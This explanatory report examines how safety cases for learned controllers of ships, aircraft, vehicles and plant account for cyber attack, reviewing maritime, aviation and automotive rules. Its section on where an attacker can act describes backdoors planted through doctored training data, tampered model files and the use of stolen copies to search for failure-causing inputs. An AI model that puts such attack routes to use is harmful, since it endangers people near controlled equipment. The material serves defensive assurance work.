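# Cyber risk assessment in safety cases for AI systems that control physical infrastructure

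## Safety cases, cyber attacks and learned controllers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write one for a specific system, such as a reactor, an oil platform or a railway signalling system, and a regulator or other outside reviewer reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. Two changes have made it harder to show that a system is acceptably safe. Industrial equipment is now connected to networks, so an attacker can sometimes cause an accident remotely. And software that learned its behaviour from data has begun to control ships, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant, where designers would once have written explicit rules.

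### Who requires a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of safety cases to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries adopted them after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and most recently high-rise housing, after 72 people died at Grenfell Tower in 2017. This reflected a change in how Britain regulates. Because detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-moving industry, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it has met that goal.

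In several industries, the duty to produce a safety case is legally binding. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses sites on condition that the operator produces an adequate safety case, according to its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. A company that runs an offshore installation without an accepted case commits an offence, according to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, enforcement guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a military project starts its case while the equipment is still a concept and keeps developing it through manufacture and into service. Trials of automated vehicles also use safety cases, and the definition in *safety case* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, closely follows the military one.

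In British practice, the operator must usually show that the risk is not only tolerable but also as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means the operator has kept reducing the risk until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator who leaves out a cheap safeguard against cyber attack, such as a second password on a maintenance link, therefore has to justify the omission even if nobody thinks an attack likely.

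None of this guarantees a good safety case. Habli and colleagues recall that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan showed how a safety case can decay into paperwork that does little for safety. They also concede to the method's critics that robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because the idea looks sound.

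### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of part, for which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give plain definitions. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts a reader can trust. The argument is the rule that gets the reader from the evidence to the claim. For a fuel storage tank, one small strand of a case might run:

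- Claim: the tank will not overflow during filling.
- Argument: an overflow needs two failures at once, one in the level controller and one in a separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet valve, and the two devices have no parts in common.
- Evidence: wiring drawings, test records for the switch, and failure data for both devices.

The middle line is the most important, because test records for a switch are not evidence about overflows until someone explains why the switch matters. A sceptical reviewer will first question the words "no parts in common" and ask whether that includes the power supply.

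Someone has to recognise that an overflow is dangerous before anyone can write the claim. An overflow is a hazard, which engineers define as a system state that can lead to harm. The looser international definition, "potential source of harm", appears in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. Finding the hazards is the hard part. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets out the traditional process in eight steps, from describing the environment to producing the finished safety case. The third step is hazard analysis, the fifth is to check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard identified, and the seventh is to verify that the finished product meets those requirements.

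By their account, no accident to a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure of verification. Investigators have traced the failures to the fifth step, and often further back to a misjudged hazard or feature of the environment. In their example, the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. An attacker is also a feature of the environment, and one that developers can easily overlook.

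### When the cause is an attacker

Suppose that the level controller on the tank fails in one filling out of a hundred, and the high-level switch does the same. If the failures are independent, both devices fail together in one filling out of 10,000:

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(switch fails) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Strictly, the second factor should be the probability that the switch fails *given* that the controller has failed. For worn contacts and corroded wires, this may be close to the switch's overall probability of failure. For an intruder who can reach both devices through the same maintenance laptop, it is near 1, and multiplying the two separate failure probabilities no longer gives a meaningful result. If such an intruder were present in one filling out of a thousand, a rate that may be impossible to estimate, the attack would cause about ten times as many overflows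 as accidental failure, and a better switch reachable through the same laptop would barely change the total.

Menon and Vidalis describe two ways in which a single breach can remove the independence that a safety argument relies on. It can defeat the separation between safety-critical code and other code on the same machine, or it can disable the secondary system that the designers installed as a backup. Every document in the evidence file can still be accurate after either kind of breach.

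Attackers can also choose when to act. A corroded switch usually fails at a harmless moment, but an attacker can wait until the tank is nearly full, the night shift is short-handed and a tanker is alongside. A successful attack can also be repeated at other sites. A stuck switch at one depot is little evidence of a fault at the next, whereas a flaw in the controller's software is present at every site running the same version until someone fixes it. For a long time, safety engineers could ignore these differences. O'Reilly's *Security requirements*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, explains that safety work can assume nobody is trying to cause an incident, while security work must assume somebody is.

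Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack and with what access, skill and resources. For the tank, it might include a dismissed contractor who knows the site and still has a working remote login but has never had access to the controller's internals. The engineers use the threat model to work out attack scenarios, each a sequence of events from the attacker's first access to a physical hazard. In one scenario, the contractor logs in, reaches the engineering workstation, raises the target level and silences the alarm. The systems at risk are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the computers that handle a company's email and accounts.

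### Two directions of harm

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two ideas, draws the same distinction but adds that the categories overlap, since a security event can become a safety accident and a safety mechanism can give an attacker a new way in. The contractor at the tank does both kinds of harm, first to the controller and then, through it, to the people near the fuel.

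Usage does not always follow this convention. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found that the sectors used "safety" and "security" inconsistently and with overlapping meanings. Two teams on the same project can therefore agree on a sentence but interpret it differently.

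Safety and security can also conflict. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a paper on the automotive cybersecurity standard, notes that a firewall installed by a security team may block legitimate messages, creating a new fault for the safety team to analyse. Access to documents is another source of conflict. The Ministry of Defence wants unclassified safety records to be easily accessible to inspectors, whereas the IET advises keeping a system's design, training methods and known limitations confidential because each of them helps an attacker. The IET holds that an insecure system offers no guarantee of safety and that a secure one may still be unsafe.

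### Learned controllers and written logic

A learned controller is a control component whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that a designer wrote. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe machine learning as exposing a computer to data that give it experience of a task, and conclude that nobody defines the objectives directly.

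A conventional controller for the tank might contain the rule "if the level passes 90 per cent, close the inlet valve". The reviewer can find that line, match it to the requirement that the tank must not overflow, and test it at 89 and 91 per cent. The reviewer can also write a short list of ways it could fail, each tied to a specific part: the sensor reads low, the valve sticks, the processor stops, or someone enters 99 instead of 90.

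Now suppose that engineers train a policy for the same tank. It takes in the level, inflow, pump speed and temperature, and outputs a valve position. Over millions of simulated fillings, the training program rewarded it for moving fuel quickly and penalised it for spills. The policy contains several thousand numerical weights, and the figure 90 need not be among them. It may close the valve in time in every test and still hold it open at a tank level of 94 per cent when it meets a combination of inflow and temperature that the simulator never produced. The reviewer has no line of code to match to the requirement. The failures that the IET lists for components of this kind, such as an input outside the training data or a lack of robustness to interference, are broad categories that do not identify a part to inspect.

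Conventional software is seldom fully verified either. As the IET acknowledges, exhaustive checking is feasible only for fairly simple algorithms, and assurance of conventional software relies on the program behaving predictably across a known range of inputs. A trained policy with frozen weights is also repeatable, since the same readings generally produce the same valve position, but a reviewer cannot infer from a tested point how the policy will behave at an untested point beside it. Lee and colleagues list further difficulties, including models that an outside supplier changes without notice, but they have mainly generative AI in mind, and those objections apply less to a small frozen controller. The loss of tracing still applies in full. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers show a product meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which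 is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". An attacker can search deliberately for the bad combination at 94 per cent, which would otherwise arise only by chance.

### Where an attacker can act

The IET maps security threats across the life of a system that uses AI, from requirements to disposal. For a learned controller, these threats occur in five places.

- Sensor inputs. The attacker changes what the controller perceives, over the network or in the physical world. The IET mentions a defaced road sign and an intense beam of light aimed at a camera. Time and position signals belong here too, since a controller that trusts a false position may steer correctly for somewhere else.
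- Training data. Someone who tampers with the data can plant a backdoor, a response that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. In the IET's example, doctored images teach a face-recognition model to associate sunglasses with a feature it recognises, and an intruder then walks into a hazardous site. The tampering may take place long before the system enters service.
- The model file and its updates. An attacker can alter the stored weights, or supply a ready-made model with concealed behaviour. Control of the update channel allows a person to replace the controller without going near the plant.
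- Operator or supervisory commands. A forged target level or a false change of mode leaves the controller working properly towards the wrong end.
- The surrounding computers. These include the operating system, the network and the hardware. An attacker who floods the machine with demanding requests may need no access to the model at all, because a valve command that arrives ten seconds late can be as bad as a wrong one.

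Only the training data and, to a large extent, the model file are specific to learned systems. Any networked controller shares the other entries, which is why the IET's first recommendation is to follow ordinary good practice in cyber security. Even so, the shared entries can affect a learned controller differently. A reviewer can predict on paper how a false level reading will affect the 90 per cent rule, but has to run the trained policy to find out how it will respond. An attacker with a stolen copy can also run the policy repeatedly until he finds readings that cause a spill.

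### Controllers that act and systems that advise

Some learned systems move a valve or rudder directly, while others only recommend a setting and leave the decision to a person. The safety case for an advisory system rests partly on the claim that the operator will notice bad advice in time and feel free to reject it, and that claim needs evidence. Habli and colleagues point out that it may fail because the operator often cannot see how the system reached its recommendation, and because staff in some organisations do not feel safe disagreeing with the system.

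An advisory system can also end up controlling equipment without anyone having decided that it should. The IET gives the example of a sensor network that uses AI to recognise patterns. The network controls nothing directly, but a downstream safety component relies on its output, so an error in the network or an attack on it can affect the physical equipment with no person in between. When engineers classify a system as advisory, they need to trace its output all the way to any equipment it could affect.

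### Five approaches

Industries have answered these difficulties in different ways. Shipping companies handle cyber risk within the safety management system, the documented procedures an organisation uses to find, control and review its safety risks. Makers of aircraft and road vehicles run separate safety and security assessments and exchange the results. Engineers in process plants rely on protection that works whatever the controller does. Government guidance on AI in OT from December 2025 covers these plants. Other engineers address attacks in the safety case itself, which a 2013 paper named security-informed safety. The remaining approach is to gather evidence about the learned controller, so that the safety case can make claims about how it behaves under attack.

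Approaches differ most sharply on whether assurance should rest partly on the controller itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object that attention has been drifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the wrong way round. Those who test and harden the controller assume that its behaviour can provide some of the assurance. Approaches also differ on whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on an attack, and on how much a reviewer can infer from a controller's test record when an attacker has read the test report. A further disagreement is how long a safety case remains valid when the software, the model and the attackers' methods all change after sign-off.

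## Shipping: cyber risk as part of the ship's safety management

A company that operates merchant ships runs a documented safety management system, and auditors check that its staff and crews follow it. The ships do not normally need a safety case like the one required for a British oil platform. In 2017 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decided that the safety management system should cover cyber risk alongside fire, fatigue and heavy weather. IMO's May 2026 code for autonomous ships keeps cyber risk in that system but adds a design approval that is much closer to a safety case.

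### Why use the system that already exists

Suppose a service technician plugs an infected laptop into a ship's steering network and the autopilot freezes. The officer on watch needs to know how to steer by hand, whom to call, and whether the technician should have been on the network. These are ordinary safety procedures, and crews already drill some of them. The officer can't tell whether the cause is sabotage or a botched update, but this hardly affects the immediate response. IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026) cover careless acts as well as malicious ones for much the same reason.

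A single system also makes one company responsible for both kinds of risk. If a new firewall blocks legitimate steering commands, the same managers must restore the commands and deal with any security gap this creates, so two departments are less likely to leave the problem to each other. The audits already take place, so adding cyber risk to them takes little extra work. IMO considers a simple application of the guidelines enough for a ship with few digital systems. An old bulk carrier with a satellite phone and a chart display, for example, has little need for a structured argument about attackers.

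### From the ISM Code to the auditor's visit

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code is mandatory for most merchant ships on international voyages. The company that operates the ship writes a safety management system. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, audits the company and issues a Document of Compliance. It can delegate this to a classification society, a body that writes technical rules for ships and surveys them. An auditor also visits each ship and issues a Safety Management Certificate if the crew follows the written procedures. Both certificates depend on repeat audits, and a ship without them cannot lawfully trade. The Code's duties are general. A company must assess the risks it has identified, set up safeguards, and find the equipment whose sudden failure could create a hazard.

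In June 2017 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee passed resolution MSC.428(98), which brought cyber risk under those general duties. According to *Cyber risk management and the safety management system*, an annex to the shipping industry's own guidelines, the resolution means that an approved safety management system should take cyber risk into account in meeting the ISM Code's objectives. The committee encouraged flag states to check this from a company's first annual audit after 1 January 2021. The resolution created no new certificate and set no technical standard.

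IMO's guidelines set out what cyber risk management should cover. The current edition (MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.4) came out on 28 May 2026. It groups the work under six functions, all of which should run continuously, and lists minimum controls for each. The last column of the table gives the sort of record an auditor could ask for.

| Function | Examples of minimum controls | Likely records |
|---|---|---|
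| Govern | A named person or body accountable for cyber security, with the authority and knowledge to do the job | Appointment letter, job description |
| Identify | An inventory of digital systems and their connections; a risk assessment of the critical ones | Inventory, dated assessment |
| Protect | Separate credentials for each user; OT networks kept apart from office networks; control of removable media; yearly training | Account list, network drawing, training records |
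| Detect | A list of relevant threats; monitoring of systems for them | Monitoring logs |
| Respond | Incident reports to the authorities within the required time | Incident log, drill reports |
| Recover | Plans for restoring critical systems; analysis of root causes | Backup records, investigation reports |

An auditor compares such records with the written procedures, questions the crew and perhaps watches a drill, but does not try to break into the network. A good auditor can still find many problems this way, such as a dismissed officer whose login still works or a network drawing that leaves out the engine maker's remote connection.

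Under "identify", the company should assess the critical systems whose sudden failure could create a hazard, which is close to the ISM Code's own test. That wording fits a pump that stops, but a company in a hurry could leave out a controller that keeps running after an attacker has deceived it, even though the same passage of the guidelines also covers data integrity.

The classification societies have tried to fill in the detail through their international association, IACS, which submitted two papers to the committee in March 2024. *The incorporation of cyber risk management in safety management systems* (2024) presented IACS Recommendation 171, on how a company can include cyber risk in its safety management system. *Proposed improvements to MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.2* (2024) argued for fuller guidance because ships were becoming more connected and more exposed.

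### What the classification societies check

IACS also has two sets of technical rules, which IMO's guidelines list among the standards to consult. Unified Requirement E26 covers the whole ship, and E27 covers individual systems and equipment. The 2023 revisions of both apply to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024, so they do not cover most ships now at sea.

For E26, the shipyard submits an inventory of the computer systems, a diagram showing the security zones in the ship's network and every connection between them, a description of how the design meets the rules, and a test procedure. A surveyor watches the tests before delivery. The owner then has to maintain a cyber security programme, which surveyors check while the ship is in service.

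For E27, the supplier of a system such as an autopilot submits an inventory and network diagram for that system, a description of its security functions, instructions for configuring it securely, and a procedure for testing those functions. The rules list 30 functions for every system in scope and 11 more for any system that communicates with an untrusted network. Most of them, such as user authentication, event logs and backups, are familiar from office computing. Two directly concern controllers. Every system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack stops normal operation, and a system that communicates with an untrusted network must check the syntax, length and content of incoming data that it uses for control.

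These rules produce test results for the actual equipment, which the ISM audit lacks. The tests show that the security functions exist and work, but they do not cover how the autopilot steers once an attacker has got past those functions. A false but well-formed position report that is off by a few hundred metres could pass a check on syntax, length and plausible range.

### Design approval for autonomous ships

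IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* applies to cargo ships on which software or remote operators do work that a crew on board would otherwise do. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The Code applies to individual functions, so it can cover a fully crewed ship with an autonomous navigation system. The flag state uses the Code where it decides that existing rules are unworkable or insufficient for the ship. The Code's standard throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

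The five stages of approval are preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship will do, where and in what weather and traffic, and who or what controls each function. It includes the operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely.

The risk assessment should cover the hazards of operating within that envelope, including any remote operations centre. The Code lists cyber incidents among these hazards, alongside software failure, fire and electric shock. The applicant should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, and should rely mainly on independent layers of mitigation, with more layers where the risk is higher. These provisions address the kind of failure in the fuel tank example,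 where one intruder reached both the controller and its backup through the same maintenance laptop. But they help only if the flag state accepts an intrusion as a foreseeable event and asks whether an attacker could reach two "independent" layers by the same route. The Code does not settle either point. None of the assessment methods it lists is primarily for analysing attacks. They include IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and STPA, a technique for finding unsafe control actions.

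The applicant also needs an approved plan for verification and validation. Among other things, the plan should consider:

- the cyber security features that protect safety-critical components;
- incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their sequence and timing;
- how systems react to faults and failures;
- fail-safe modes and fallback states.

Simulation can supply some of the results but should not replace full-scale tests. For final approval, the applicant submits a summary of why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and links the design documents and test reports to the plan. The package therefore contains claims, evidence and something like an argument, although the term "safety case" does not appear in the Code.

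### Lost links and compromised control centres

The provisions on communications are the most concrete in the Code. The link between ship and shore should keep working after any single failure, and the systems at both ends should ensure that messages arrive intact and come from authenticated sources. If the link degrades, the ship should respond, where necessary by entering a fallback state. A fallback state is a condition the designers chose in advance, such as holding position or anchoring, for a ship that can no longer stay within its operational envelope. The applicant should assess the risk of each fallback state and be able to test the steps into and out of it. If the assessed risk requires it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

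Under the Code, the company needs a way to detect early if an intruder takes over the remote operations centre, and a separate mechanism to isolate the centre and shut off its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another control location takes over, possibly the ship itself. The ship may reconnect to the centre only after someone has validated that the centre is secure again.

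This design is sound and does not depend on how well the ship's controller behaves, but each step relies on somebody noticing the breach. The general rule for fallback has the same weakness, because it takes effect when the ship leaves its operational envelope. A false position, unlike a lost link, may not be obvious. If the navigation system accepts it, the ship can be heading for a shoal while all its software shows it well inside the envelope. Interference with satellite navigation can create a false position from outside the ship, without a login or network access.

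The remaining safeguard is human control. A master, ashore or on board, is always responsible, and the crew or remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, doubts that a function under such a rule can be fully autonomous in practice. The safety argument depends on whether the operator can see that something is wrong. An independent override is little use if the operator's display shows the same error as the controller, and the Code does not require the operator's picture of the situation to come from sensors other than the controller's.

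The Code also weakens one of the best arguments for this approach, that a single company is responsible for everything. A different company may run the remote operations centre under its own safety management system, which is supposed to supplement the ship's. Cyber risks to autonomous functions belong in the ship's safety management system, but the response to a compromised centre belongs in the ship security plan, which has restricted access and falls under a separate code on maritime security. A reviewer tracing an attack from the centre to the rudder may therefore have to read three sets of documents from two companies.

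### No provision on machine learning

IMO (2026) announced the Code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships into global shipping, but the Code itself mentions neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning. IMO meant it to be technology neutral, so the same provisions apply to a trained collision-avoidance policy and a set of hand-written rules.

Several of the chapter's software principles are nevertheless harder for trained software to meet. Software should be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making, with auditable data sources. It should have an explicit operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and be able to detect whether it is still within that range. Its developers should prevent "unintended bias". Read literally, the explainability principle would exclude many neural networks, because nobody can trace their steering commands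 to a rule. The flag state will probably accept less in practice, but the chapter gives no test or threshold for how much explanation is enough. The Code also does not address tampered training data, stolen model files or deliberate searches for inputs that make the controller fail. The verification plan's item on unexpected inputs comes closest, but an applicant could satisfy it by testing the software with a few hundred corrupted messages.

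Updates are another weak point. An update that may affect the security or stability of software can count as a major modification, which calls for an additional survey. But a change requires part of the risk assessment to be repeated only if it alters the concept of operations. A shipowner could argue that a retrained controller needs no new assessment because it does the same job in the same waters and leaves that document unchanged. The Maritime Safety Committee approved separate guidelines on maintaining navigation and communication software at the May 2026 session where it adopted the Code. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes them in its list of circulars.

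### What a clean audit proves

The main objection to this approach is that a safety management system shows that a process exists, and the process may have little to do with how a given controller behaves under attack. Two sister ships could have the same procedures, drills, training records and network drawings, but different learned controllers. When a false radar echo appears ahead, one controller slows the ship and calls the operator, while the other turns it towards the rocks. Both ships would pass the same audit, and their identical records would give a reviewer no evidence of the most important difference between them.

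Good passwords, separate networks and trained crews make it less likely that an attacker reaches the controller through the ship's computers. A safety case can use them as evidence for that claim, but not for the claim that the ship will be safe if an attacker does get in. They offer much less protection against false signals that arrive by radio or through a camera.

Defenders of the shipping approach can reply that this criticism applies to the ISM audit but not to the MASS Code. Because the Code sets goals, each applicant has to justify a particular ship, in particular waters, with its own risk assessment and tests. The Code's text largely supports this reply. The flag state and the applicant agree on the evaluation criteria for that ship, the hazards include cyber incidents, and the test plan covers both the security features and the fallback states. An applicant who took all of this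 seriously would produce most of what a security-minded reviewer wants.

A conventional ship can also be a demanding benchmark, because its crew can check the displayed position by eye. A mate who sees a lighthouse on the wrong side of the bow knows that the displayed position is false. If an autonomous ship has to be as safe as a conventional one, the applicant ought to show what replaces this visual check and test the replacement against false positions.

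But an applicant could also satisfy the Code with much less. The Code doesn't require a threat model, so nobody has to state whether the ship should withstand an amateur hacker or a navy. Communications should be designed so that "reasonably foreseeable" security incidents do not compromise every other system, but the Code does not define the phrase. Its general provision on cyber security in system design is one sentence long. The benchmark includes no figure for how often attackers endanger conventional ships, and flag states can agree to waive whole chapters on specific functions. Friedman, working from an advanced draft, also found no in-depth treatment of cyber risk, and complained that the draft dealt mainly with risks to the ship's systems and hardly at all with risks that those systems create for others. The adopted text still lacks an in-depth treatment, but it partly addresses her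 second complaint by providing that fallback states should not increase the threat to other ships or infrastructure.

The quality of the justification will therefore depend largely on the flag state. An authority with its own cyber specialists can use the chapter on risk assessment to require an attack analysis of the controller. Another authority can accept a paragraph under "cyber incidents" that refers to the company's password policy, and that approval would still be valid under the Code.

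### Binding rules in 2032 at the earliest

The Code is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026, and its provisions are worded as what companies "should" do. IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a classification society's account of the session, describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit it. The timetable has slipped before. In 2022, the plan was for binding rules from 1 January 2028, according to *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022).

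In the meantime, IMO wants to learn from use in what it calls an experience-building phase. The committee is due to set up a working group on the framework for that phase at its next session, in December 2026, so as of early October IMO has not published what governments should report. According to DNV, IMO could adopt the mandatory code before the phase is complete. A few years of voyages should provide a good deal of evidence about sensor faults and lost links, but may provide very little about attacks. A small fleet could go years without attracting a capable attacker, and those years would not show whether its controllers could cope with one.

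IMO is also planning a Maritime Cyber Code, which could supply some of the detail that the MASS Code lacks. The new code will also be non-mandatory. DNV reports that the committee has approved a road map for it and that a working group will meet in 2027.

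## Aviation and road vehicles: separate but linked safety and security assessments

A shipping company handles cyber risk in the same safety management system as every other risk, but makers of aircraft and cars assess it separately. One group of specialists assesses what happens when parts of the vehicle fail, another assesses what an attacker could do to it, and the two exchange results at agreed points. Both assessments deal with the design of a particular product, so they can examine the controller more directly than an audit of company procedures can. But both teams can miss the most important question about a learned controller, which is how it behaves when an attacker has altered its inputs.

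### Why keep two assessments

Safety and security engineers differ over secrecy and over whether to expect an opponent, and they also rely on different evidence. Engineers can learn from service records how often a brake valve sticks, but they have no comparable record of how often somebody will forge a brake command. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that a single measure covering both safety and security would discard too much information about uncertainty.

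Specialists also tend to misjudge work outside their own field. A safety engineer who sees "encrypted" on a network drawing may treat the connection as secure without asking whether every car of that model uses the same key. Johnson and Kelly warn that this sort of ignorance can make people overconfident in a safety argument.

Separate assessments are also more practical, because security specialists are scarce and many joint methods need everyone in the same room. One architecture review that Johnson and Kelly discuss typically takes four days. Several major security patches can come out in the time it takes to repeat a full joint analysis. With separate assessments, the security team can keep up with the patches and call in the safety team only when a patch affects a hazard.

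The case for separate safety and security assessments depends on how well the two are linked. If the teams work in isolation, conflicts surface late, when design changes are expensive, and the two sets of documents become inconsistent. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), guidance from the UK government, warns that unmanaged conflicts between security, safety and human factors can introduce more failure modes.

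### How aircraft makers assess attacks

RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publish the same airworthiness security process under two numbers, DO-326A and ED-202A. A companion document, DO-356A or ED-203A, gives the methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts these standards as a way for makers of large aeroplanes to meet EASA's security requirements. The process runs alongside the ordinary safety assessment and follows a plan agreed between the manufacturer and the authority.

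An airliner might have a learned controller that manages its descent using wind and navigation data, which ground staff load over a wireless link at the gate. Security engineers first define the scope of the assessment. They list the equipment and data that need protection, record every outside connection, and state their assumptions about the people and networks at the other end. The process covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and jamming. Tampering with the wind data is therefore in scope, but painting false markings on a runway to fool a camera probably isn't, even though a learned vision system may be vulnerable to it.

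The engineers then look for threat conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft that an attacker could cause. They take the severity of each from the safety assessment, in which safety engineers have already classed failures from minor to catastrophic. If the safety engineers classed an undetected descent below the safe altitude as catastrophic, the same class applies when an attacker causes it.

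Two sources of altitude data almost never fail together by accident, but one forged file could corrupt both, so the probability of accidental joint failure does not apply to an attack. The security engineers therefore have to examine combinations of failures that the safety team was right to dismiss.

For each threat condition, the security engineers trace the routes an attacker could take and judge how well the existing protection blocks them. They compare the resulting threat level with the severity of the condition to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add a security measure, such as a digital signature on the wind data, and repeat the assessment. The safety engineers then check whether the new measure can fail dangerously, for instance by rejecting a genuine file and leaving the controller with yesterday's wind data.

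The evidence includes design reviews and tests of the security measures, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. DO-356A also calls for "refutation", in which testers try to defeat the protection instead of confirming that it works. Refutation is the closest the process comes to testing the aircraft under attack, but testers can satisfy it by attacking the signature check without feeding false wind data to the controller behind it.

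In her doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson (2020) credits DO-326A with a defined process that allows for change over a system's life. But she finds that it only partly explains how to link the two sets of models, that information flows mainly in one direction, and that the argument about technical risk remains implicit. The implicit argument is the most serious of these weaknesses for a safety case, because reviewers cannot challenge unwritten reasoning.

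### Part-IS: the organisations around the aircraft

An attacker may find it easier to reach the descent controller through a maintenance company or an airline's data office than through the aircraft's own defences. The EU addresses this with Part-IS, a pair of regulations that require aviation organisations to run an information security management system. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity EASA Part-IS Sets New Information Security Obligations* (2026) lists maintenance organisations, air operators and air navigation service providers among those covered. According to EASA, Regulation 2023/203, which covers these three groups, has applied since 22 February 2026, and Regulation 2022/1645, which covers manufacturers and airports, has applied since 16 October 2025.

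Each organisation must identify the information security risks that could affect aviation safety, reduce those it cannot accept, and detect, handle and report incidents. It must also consider risks that come through suppliers and partners. The airline in the example would need to establish who can change the wind files and which contractors can connect at the gate.

These records can support an assumption in the aircraft's security assessment, such as "only authorised staff load data". Like a ship's safety management system, they are not evidence of what the controller does with a false file. Aviation at least has a separate product assessment that can cover this.

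### Aviation's rules for machine learning are still drafts

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA hopes to extend the framework later to aviation domains that the Act does not name. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which is non-binding guidance. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, the training by reward and penalty that produced the fuel tank policy. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent.

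EASA's published questions about attacks are sensible but general. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask how an applicant protected its training data, how it verified the model's robustness, and how it will detect cyber threats after deployment. The paper sets no standard for acceptable answers. Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, includes separate information security objectives, which EASA grades by risk. Under these objectives, applicants identify security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning, and verify the countermeasures.

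Manufacturers are also waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, a technical standard on developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE is writing it with SAE International, an engineering standards body. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

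The same page lists a separate report on information security concerns for AI-based systems, also a draft due on that date. The new documents therefore keep the old division between safety and security. An analysis of how well ED-324 suits reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027. Manufacturers that use reinforcement learning to train controllers may therefore have the standard six months before they have guidance on whether it suits their systems.

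### Impact and attack feasibility in road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a condition of selling a car in the many countries that apply it. The EU has applied it to new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, which is valid for up to three years. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle, for which it must assess the vehicle's risks and show that the protection works. The regulation lists threats and countermeasures to consider but has no scale for rating risks, and manufacturers commonly use the one in ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published in 2021.

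Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers start with a damage scenario, such as a car that brakes hard on a busy motorway. They rate its impact on safety, finance, operation and privacy as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety scale follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, so an injury counts as severe if it is fatal or the victim's survival is uncertain.

They then work out the attack paths and rate the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. One method in the annexes scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, and a higher total means a lower feasibility rating. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Feasibility measures the effort an attack would take, not the chance that anyone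 will attempt it, and engineers disagree about how far one can substitute for the other.

### From the attack rating to the safety case

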